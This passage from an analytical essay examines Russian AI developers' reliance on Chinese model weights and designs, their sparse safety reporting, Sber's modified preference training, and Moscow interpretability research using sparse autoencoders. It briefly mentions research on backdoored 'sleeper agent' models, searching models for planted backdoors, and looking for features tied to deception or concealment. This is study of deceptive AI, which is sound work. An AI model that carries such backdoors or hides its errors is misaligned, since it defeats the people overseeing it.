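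Politics can also make collaboration difficult. About half of the Russian academics in Novaya Gazeta Europe's first count had publicly opposed the invasion, and colleagues in Moscow may not want to be their co-authors. Emigrants may also lack the standing to help. Ding found that Russian scholars became less prominent in research in most of the countries where they worked, and a junior member of someone else's laboratory can't offer a former student a place there.

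The argument about demand leads to a further objection. A safety researcher whom no Russian employer wants to hire contributes little by staying. If they join a foreign laboratory with better models and publish their results, former colleagues can read work that would not otherwise exist. Sber and Yandex, however, will pay capability researchers to stay and will use what they produce. On this view, Russia loses more capability than safety when researchers emigrate, at least until somebody there wants safety work done.

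Researchers could start by comparing departure rates. They could match each person with a Russian affiliation who published on interpretability, robustness or alignment before 2022 with a capability researcher of similar age and citation count, and see who moved. They would also have to check who still wrote papers with people in Russia afterwards, because a high departure rate alone could mean either that Russia lost its expertise in the field or that researchers there now have many contacts abroad.

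## What these developers take from published work

The engineers who stayed in Russia have kept up well with foreign work on making models more capable. In November 2026 Yandex released a language model with a new kind of attention that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, had published about a year earlier. Foreign safety methods are much harder to find in Russian products, although researchers in Moscow publish papers that use the main interpretability techniques.

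### Chinese weights and Chinese designs

Developers can gain capability cheaply by starting from another developer's weights. T-Bank's T-Pro and T-Lite and MTS's Cotype build on successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets, and Yandex used the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B to make YandexGPT 5 Pro. T-Bank says building on existing models saves up to 90 per cent of the cost of training from scratch (The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*).

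*T-pro 2.0* (2026) describes how T-Bank's engineers adapted Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model. They replaced 34,000 rarely used entries in its vocabulary with Cyrillic ones, so that the model splits Russian words into fewer pieces. They then filtered about 14 million instructions down to 468,000 and had two larger Chinese models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, write candidate answers, eight for each instruction. Another model they had made from Qwen3-32B helped choose among the answers.

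Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers describe the architecture as modelled on DeepSeek's. Sber launched its current flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Sber launches GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as open source AI*). The model has 432 billion parameters and uses 28 billion of them for each token. Its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, lists multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, alongside layers of "linear attention".

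Ordinary attention stores a record of every earlier token, so a long document takes up a lot of memory. Linear attention stores a table of fixed size and updates it at each token. In the version Sber chose, the layer computes what the table already predicts and adds only the difference. Sber's new model combines both kinds of attention and needs about a quarter as much memory per token as its previous flagship. It averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, compared with 46.2 for the previous flagship and 61.0 for DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025.

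Yandex has moved from adapting an existing model to building its own with designs from other groups. It built its October 2025 model by training Qwen3-235B further, but trained the November 2026 one from scratch, as its Alice AI team explains in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The new model's attention layers use a design partly from Moonshot, and its training algorithm, Muon, comes from a group of mainly American researchers. The model answered 86.5 per cent of a set of Russian factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has more than three times as many parameters. It did much worse than DeepSeek's model on English trivia.

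The Alice AI team also had to fix published methods that did not work as expected. At the learning rate its scaling laws predicted, activity in the model's experts grew unstably, so the team added a penalty to control it. Some data augmentation methods that had worked in short trials needed substantial revision for the full run. So Yandex employs people who can find out why a method fails at scale, which is an example of tacit knowledge about building capable models.

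GigaChat 3.5 and the new Alice model show that at least two Russian companies can train models from scratch, although the Russia Program argues that Russian companies can only adapt existing models on small clusters. The two companies may also have had a political reason to train their own, since only an entirely Russian model can qualify for "sovereign" status.

Some of the better-known Persian models are built on American ones. PersianMind, which researchers at the University of Tehran released in 2024, started from Meta's Llama 2. Dorna, from the Iranian company Part, started from the chat version of Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Both are small models from two years ago, and newer Iranian models may be built on something else.

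### What the developers report about safety

Russian developers describe their architectures in detail and their safety work briefly, if at all. In the table, "not reported" means the developer's document does not mention such work, though the developer may have done it. "Not done" means the developer says it skipped the step.

| Release | Taken from abroad for capability | Safety training | Safety tests and filters |
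|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat models described in 2025 | Mixture-of-experts design influenced by DeepSeek | Annotators judged safety among other qualities | Harmlessness scores, and a "censorship filter" for paying developers |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (July 2026) | Latent attention and linear attention | Preference training and reinforcement learning, with safety aims not reported | Red-teaming, dangerous-capability tests and interpretability not reported |
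| T-Pro 2.0 | Qwen weights, with Qwen and DeepSeek models as teachers | Preference training to improve answers | Main tests cover knowledge, dialogue and reasoning; extra filter on the public demo not done |
| Alice base model (November 2026) | Moonshot's attention and the Muon algorithm | Comes after this stage, since this is a base model | One test can count "I don't know" separately from wrong answers |

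Yandex has also released a small chat model, YandexGPT 5 Lite Instruct, with "basic ethical settings" that customers can adapt, according to www1.ru's *Yandex Unveils New AI Model* (2025). The phrase could cover anything from refusing to explain how to make a bomb to avoiding rude words.

Sber's GigaChat team gives a fuller account in *GigaChat Family* (2025). Professional trainers rated dialogues for safety, accuracy and how well they followed instructions. However, the paper's breakdown of the roughly 250,000 training examples for one open model has no separate category for safety. Its nine categories include science, text editing and business.

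The team also tested its models on a Russian version of questions that Anthropic researchers published in 2021. Each question offers two answers, and the model has to pick the more honest, helpful or harmless one. GigaChat 2 MAX scored 94.8 per cent on harmlessness, the same as the human benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 93.1 per cent.

This does adopt a published safety method, but the test is weak. The scores correspond to 58 questions on harmlessness, of which GigaChat got 55 right, Claude 54, and Mixtral 8x22B, an older French model, 56. The questions also test only whether a model can recognise the harmless answer when it sees one, and a model that can do this could still help someone build a weapon.

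The team also reports a score for cybersecurity knowledge, but treats it as a skill, with higher scores being better. A dangerous-capability test would instead measure how much the model could help an inexperienced attacker.

### How Sber changed preference training

Sber's engineers did more than copy one method with roots in alignment research. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, is a simpler relative of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It trains a model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate model to predict people's preferences. For each pair, training minimises

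loss = −log σ(β(g − b))

Here g is the logarithm of how many times more likely the good answer has become since training began, b is the same for the bad answer, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start, g and b are both zero, so the loss is 0.69.

The formula has a flaw, because the loss can fall even when the good answer becomes less likely. If training makes the good answer half as likely as before and the bad answer a tenth as likely, then g − b is log 5, and with β set to 1 the loss falls to 0.18, a large improvement by this measure. The lost probability has moved to answers that nobody has rated, and some of these may be false.

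The GigaChat team blamed hallucinations and instability on DPO's focus on the gap between good and bad answers. It gave the two kinds of answer separate weights and added a term to stabilize training. The version with DPO scored 46 out of 58 on harmlessness, compared with 44 for the version without it, and 49 out of 59 on helpfulness, compared with 46. The honesty score was the same for both, but the score on a hard mathematics test was lower with DPO, at 39 per cent compared with 46.

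The team understands the method well enough to diagnose this problem, but used it mostly to please users. In its list of limitations, the team writes that it "aligned" the models to give long, attractive chat answers, which some people may find too wordy. The "Alignment" section of the GigaChat 3.5 card credits reinforcement learning with better instruction-following and better results in head-to-head comparisons of chatbots. In both documents, alignment means reliably doing what users want, and neither mentions a test for deception.

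Many developers who face no sanctions publish model cards with similar gaps, so isolation need not be the cause.

### Safety training that arrives inside the weights

T-Pro 2.0 may have inherited a tendency to refuse dangerous requests from its Qwen weights. It may also have learned some refusals from the answers of its larger teacher models, or lost some in T-Bank's own training. The public demo adds no filter, so it relies on whatever refusals the model still makes.

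T-Bank could easily measure this inheritance by giving Qwen3-32B and T-Pro the same few hundred dangerous requests, in both Russian and English, and comparing how often each refuses. The demo already shows the two models' answers side by side, so an outsider could try this too. A model can inherit political habits in the same way. The Russia Program notes that DeepSeek's models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line on sensitive topics, and a Russian developer might not notice this until a customer asked about a topic such as Taiwan.

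### A Russian study of reasoning features

Russian researchers use safety tools more readily than Russian product developers do. The most ambitious example, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), looked for the features that a reasoning model uses when it expresses doubt, considers alternatives or checks its work. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. All seven researchers worked at institutions in Moscow, including AIRI, Skoltech, the HSE university and Sber's AI division.

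They began with words. Using a public collection of problems, they compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with ordinary worked solutions and picked ten words that are typical of the reasoning, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". Then they trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They gave each feature a score:

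score = (its share of all feature activity near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (its share elsewhere)

H measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature that accounts for 2 per cent of activity near the words and 0.5 per cent elsewhere scores 0.015 if it responds to all ten equally. If it responds equally to just two, H is 0.30 and the score is only about 0.004. The formula favours features that seem to represent a general habit of reasoning over those that respond to one or two words.

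The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 corresponded to uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They strengthened some of these while the model worked on test problems, by adding each feature's direction to the model's activations at twice its highest observed strength. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average reasoning length in tokens in brackets.

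| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12,400) | 93.2 (3,900) | 50.0 (7,900) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14,100) | 94.0 (4,700) | 51.0 (9,000) |
| 61104 | 66.7 (12,000) | 95.0 (3,600) | 53.0 (7,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11,100) | 93.0 (3,400) | 46.5 (6,700) |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that amplifying certain features lengthens the reasoning and is associated with better results. This holds for feature 16778, but feature 61104, which produced the largest gain, made the reasoning slightly shorter on all three tests. That gain is also less impressive than it looks, because the model solved only four more of AIME's 30 problems, 20 instead of 16. The team chose nine of the ten features it tested fully because they did best on MATH-500, which inflates the results on that test in particular.

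The team also tested where the features come from. They trained an autoencoder on the original Llama model, then trained it further on the reasoning model, on text full of reasoning, or on both. None of the 46 features was present before the further training. Reasoning text alone produced 4 per cent of them and the reasoning model alone produced none, but the two together produced 51 or 60 per cent, depending on which was introduced first. This suggests that most of the features belong to the reasoning model rather than to the text. The researchers think the rest may be missing because they adapted an existing autoencoder instead of training a new one.

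### How well the Russian study holds up

The researchers picked features by their activity around particular words, so some of those features may only detect the words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem in the approach generally. It gives a mathematical argument that the pressure to use few features can favour stable cues, such as a typical word, over the more varied activity behind the behaviour. It then proposes a test in which researchers insert the suspect words into text that contains no reasoning. If a supposed reasoning feature still switches on, it was probably detecting the words. The paper also uses a language model to help look for counterexamples.

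Galichin's team can partly answer the criticism, because strengthening the features changed how well the model solved problems. But a feature that stands for "wait" could have the same effect by making the model write "wait" and then check its work. A team that knew only the Russian paper might be too confident that the paper had found the mechanism of reasoning. The criticism is public, though, and researchers in Moscow can run the proposed test.

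### What the study took from abroad

Apart from the scoring formula, most of what the Russian paper used came from abroad. DeepSeek and Meta supplied the models, Anthropic had published the training settings, and the training text came from two public collections. GPT-4o helped to interpret the features, although OpenAI does not offer its services in Russia. The method of tracing features through successive stages of training also came from Anthropic, which had published it in late 2024. The first version of the Russian paper appeared only a few months later, in March 2025. That is very fast, but a research paper takes much less time than a large model, so a direct comparison with Yandex's year would be unfair.

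Anthropic had tried the tracing method on "sleeper agents", models with a planted backdoor. The Moscow team used it to study reasoning and went on to improve scores in mathematics. The same researchers could presumably use it to search a Chinese model for a backdoor, which might interest their funders. The work had a grant from Russia's Ministry of Economic Development and support under an agreement with the Ivannikov Institute. The institute would run the state's values test and has long worked on "trusted" AI. This funding is some evidence that the Russian state will pay for interpretability research, whatever its reasons.

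The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an American society, published the paper in the proceedings of its 2026 conference, a leading one in the field, although AIRI and Skoltech are both on the SDN sanctions list. Evidently, not all American organisers apply the sanctions rules as NeurIPS does.

Local researchers also seem to be building up experience. The team took its automatic method of interpreting features from a 2025 paper by Kuznetsov and colleagues on detecting AI-written text. Two of the team's members, Polina Druzhinina and Anton Razzhigaev, had worked on that paper. Moscow therefore has at least one group that has used sparse autoencoders on several problems and can teach others. The argument about personal contact suggests that an isolated country would lack such a group.

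### Interpretability at T-Bank and in products

T-Bank has its own interpretability researchers. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, Alibaba's open text-to-speech model. They found features for particular speech sounds, laughter, accents and the speaker's gender. By strengthening the right feature, they raised the probability of laughter from 2 to 79 per cent, and could also change the speed of the speech or the speaker's apparent gender without changing the words.

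Two of the four researchers, Nikita Balagansky and Daniil Gavrilov, had earlier contributed to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), which traces features from one layer of a model to the next. Like Galichin's team, they drew on Gemma Scope and Anthropic's research. T-Bank's group can use and extend these methods.

A bank can use a more natural synthetic voice, and customers will also pay for better reasoning. Neither project looks for deception or hidden aims. Companies may therefore be adopting interpretability as they did human feedback, by taking the parts that improve their products. This is still useful for safety, because someone who has learned to find a feature for laughter has practised most of the steps needed to look for a feature that activates when a model conceals an error.

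It is unclear whether any of this work has reached a product. Galichin's and Koriagin's teams studied foreign models, and a feature from one model can't simply be copied to another. Sber would have to train new autoencoders to look for reasoning features in GigaChat. One member of Galichin's team, Elena Tutubalina, also works at Sber, so the company could consult her. The GigaChat 3.5 model card doesn't mention interpretability, but a company might use such tools without disclosing it.

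### Counts of safety papers by country

Individual papers can show what Russian researchers can do, but not how common such work is. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counts AI safety articles by country. Its figures for 2019 to 2024 credit an article to every country where an author worked.

| Country | AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
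| United States | 11,829 | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% |
| Japan (tenth) | 931 | 2% |

Neither Russia nor Iran is among the top ten countries, so each published at most 931 articles. No Russian company is among the ten most active either. The tenth, China's Baidu, published 76 articles, so Sber and Yandex published at most 76 each.

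A country's absence from the top ten for AI safety articles is limited evidence of its priorities. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* finds that safety makes up only about 2 per cent of AI research worldwide. At that rate, a country would need to publish about 47,000 AI articles in six years to match Japan's 931 on safety. A smaller research system would miss the top ten even if its researchers cared about safety as much as researchers elsewhere.

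A fairer measure divides a country's share of the world's safety articles by its share of all AI articles. A ratio of 1 means the country works on safety about as much as average. In Hyuk Kim's count for 38 North, China produced about 860,000 of 2.5 million AI papers, or 34 per cent. It produced 12 per cent of safety articles, so its ratio is roughly 0.35. The two counts use different databases, definitions and years, and ETO lacks locations for some authors, so the true figure is probably higher. But ETO also finds that Chinese researchers are less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole.

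A low share of AI safety articles, relative to a country's share of all AI articles, would not be enough to show the effect of isolation in Russia or Iran. China's share is also low, though it publishes constantly at the leading conferences. If Russia turned out to have 1.5 per cent of all AI articles and 0.5 per cent of those on safety, its ratio of 0.33 would be similar to China's. Only a ratio lower than China's would suggest that isolation had an effect.

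ETO's method has limits that affect isolated countries in particular. It counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, but Russian academics also publish in Russian. It assigns people to the country where they work, so when a researcher moves from Tehran to Switzerland, their later papers count toward Switzerland. A machine-learning model classifies articles as safety research and makes some mistakes. The definition of safety is deliberately broad and includes security, so a Russian paper on protecting a face-recognition camera from tampering could count. The method also misses internal tests at companies that publish nothing.

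The figures also end in 2024, before the interpretability papers from AIRI and T-Bank appeared. The share of safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences has risen quickly since then, so a country that published at a steady rate would have fallen further behind.

### If Chinese models became unavailable

Russian developers depend on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away. If the releases stopped, nobody could take back the weights they had already downloaded. The Russia Program points out that this makes open models very different from cloud services, which Western companies cut off within months in 2022. T-Bank and MTS could keep adapting the last Qwen model they had, while developers elsewhere switched to newer ones.

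They would then have to keep using an ageing model or pay much more to train their own. If building on Qwen really saves 90 per cent, training a comparable model from scratch would cost ten times as much. T-Bank would also lose access to newer teacher models to generate its training examples. American open-weight models could replace some of the Chinese ones. The Russia Program would like the United States to release more of them for civilian developers, partly to reduce Russia's dependence on China.

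Sber and Yandex would be in a better position because they can already train their own models. They would suffer more if Chinese laboratories also stopped publishing papers. Both have good engineers who can adapt a foreign design, but inventing one is much harder, and failed experiments use up scarce chips. Iranian universities would probably suffer most if American and Chinese releases both ended, because few of them could afford to train even a medium-sized model.

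The effect on safety would be mixed. A company forced to train its own model would lose the refusals that came with the weights it had been using. Sber's small base model, for example, picked the harmless answer on 32 of the 58 questions, hardly better than guessing, compared with 44 after chat training. But a company that trained its own model would know what went into it and have less reason to worry about a foreign backdoor.

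Research would suffer differently, because Galichin's and Koriagin's teams rely on foreign researchers for new methods and criticism. They could keep using the models they already have, and a fault such as deception can be studied in an old model. But if foreign publication had stopped in 2025, Moscow's researchers would have had a method for finding reasoning features without the later paper that explains how it might mislead them. Russia has so few safety specialists that it might have taken a long time for anyone there to notice the problem.

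### How much hardware safety work needs

Russian AI companies were already short of chips and electricity when Ukrainian drones hit data centres belonging to Sber and Yandex in October 2026. The sites accounted for about 11 per cent of the country's data-centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex permanently lost 3 per cent of the affected customers' data. Replacement hardware is hard to find because Russia has no factories that can make advanced processors, and Chinese manufacturers fear US sanctions too much to make them for Russian firms (The Russia Program). Even before the strikes, Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, had said that developing Russian AI was very difficult in current conditions (BFM.ru).

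This shortage is a poor explanation for thin safety work, because most safety methods need little computing power compared with training a model. For example, Sber reports that training its small base model produced 251 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The first chat version brought the total to 253 tonnes and the version with DPO to 255, so all the later training, including any safety training, added less than 2 per cent to emissions.

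Interpretability takes even less compute. Galichin's team trained its main autoencoder on a billion tokens. By the same rough count as before, that takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or four and a half days on one consumer graphics card. Training Sber's small base model took roughly 10,000 times as many operations. A large company also has enough compute to test for rare failures. Running 30,000 test conversations of 2,000 tokens each on GigaChat 3.5 would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so the test might need ten times as much chip time as that count implies, but this would still be very little for Sber.

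GigaChat 3.5, like DeepSeek-R1, would be hard for outsiders to study. It takes up 432 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, and Sber's instructions for running it are written for a machine with eight powerful processors. Few Russian university groups can reserve such a machine for weeks, especially when paying customers are waiting for the same chips. This is unfortunate because Sber has also released checkpoints from the model's training, which researchers could use to find out when an unwanted behavior first appeared.

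Sber's older open model, with 20 billion parameters, is a more practical subject. At 8 bits it takes up 20 gigabytes, so it fits on a single consumer graphics card. A student in Moscow could record its activations, train an autoencoder on them and look for features linked to deception, all without Sber's help or permission. Galichin's team had a good reason to choose DeepSeek's model instead, since Sber says its own early models lacked advanced reasoning. But the model, tools and computing power needed to study how a Russian chatbot refuses or evades questions are already available.
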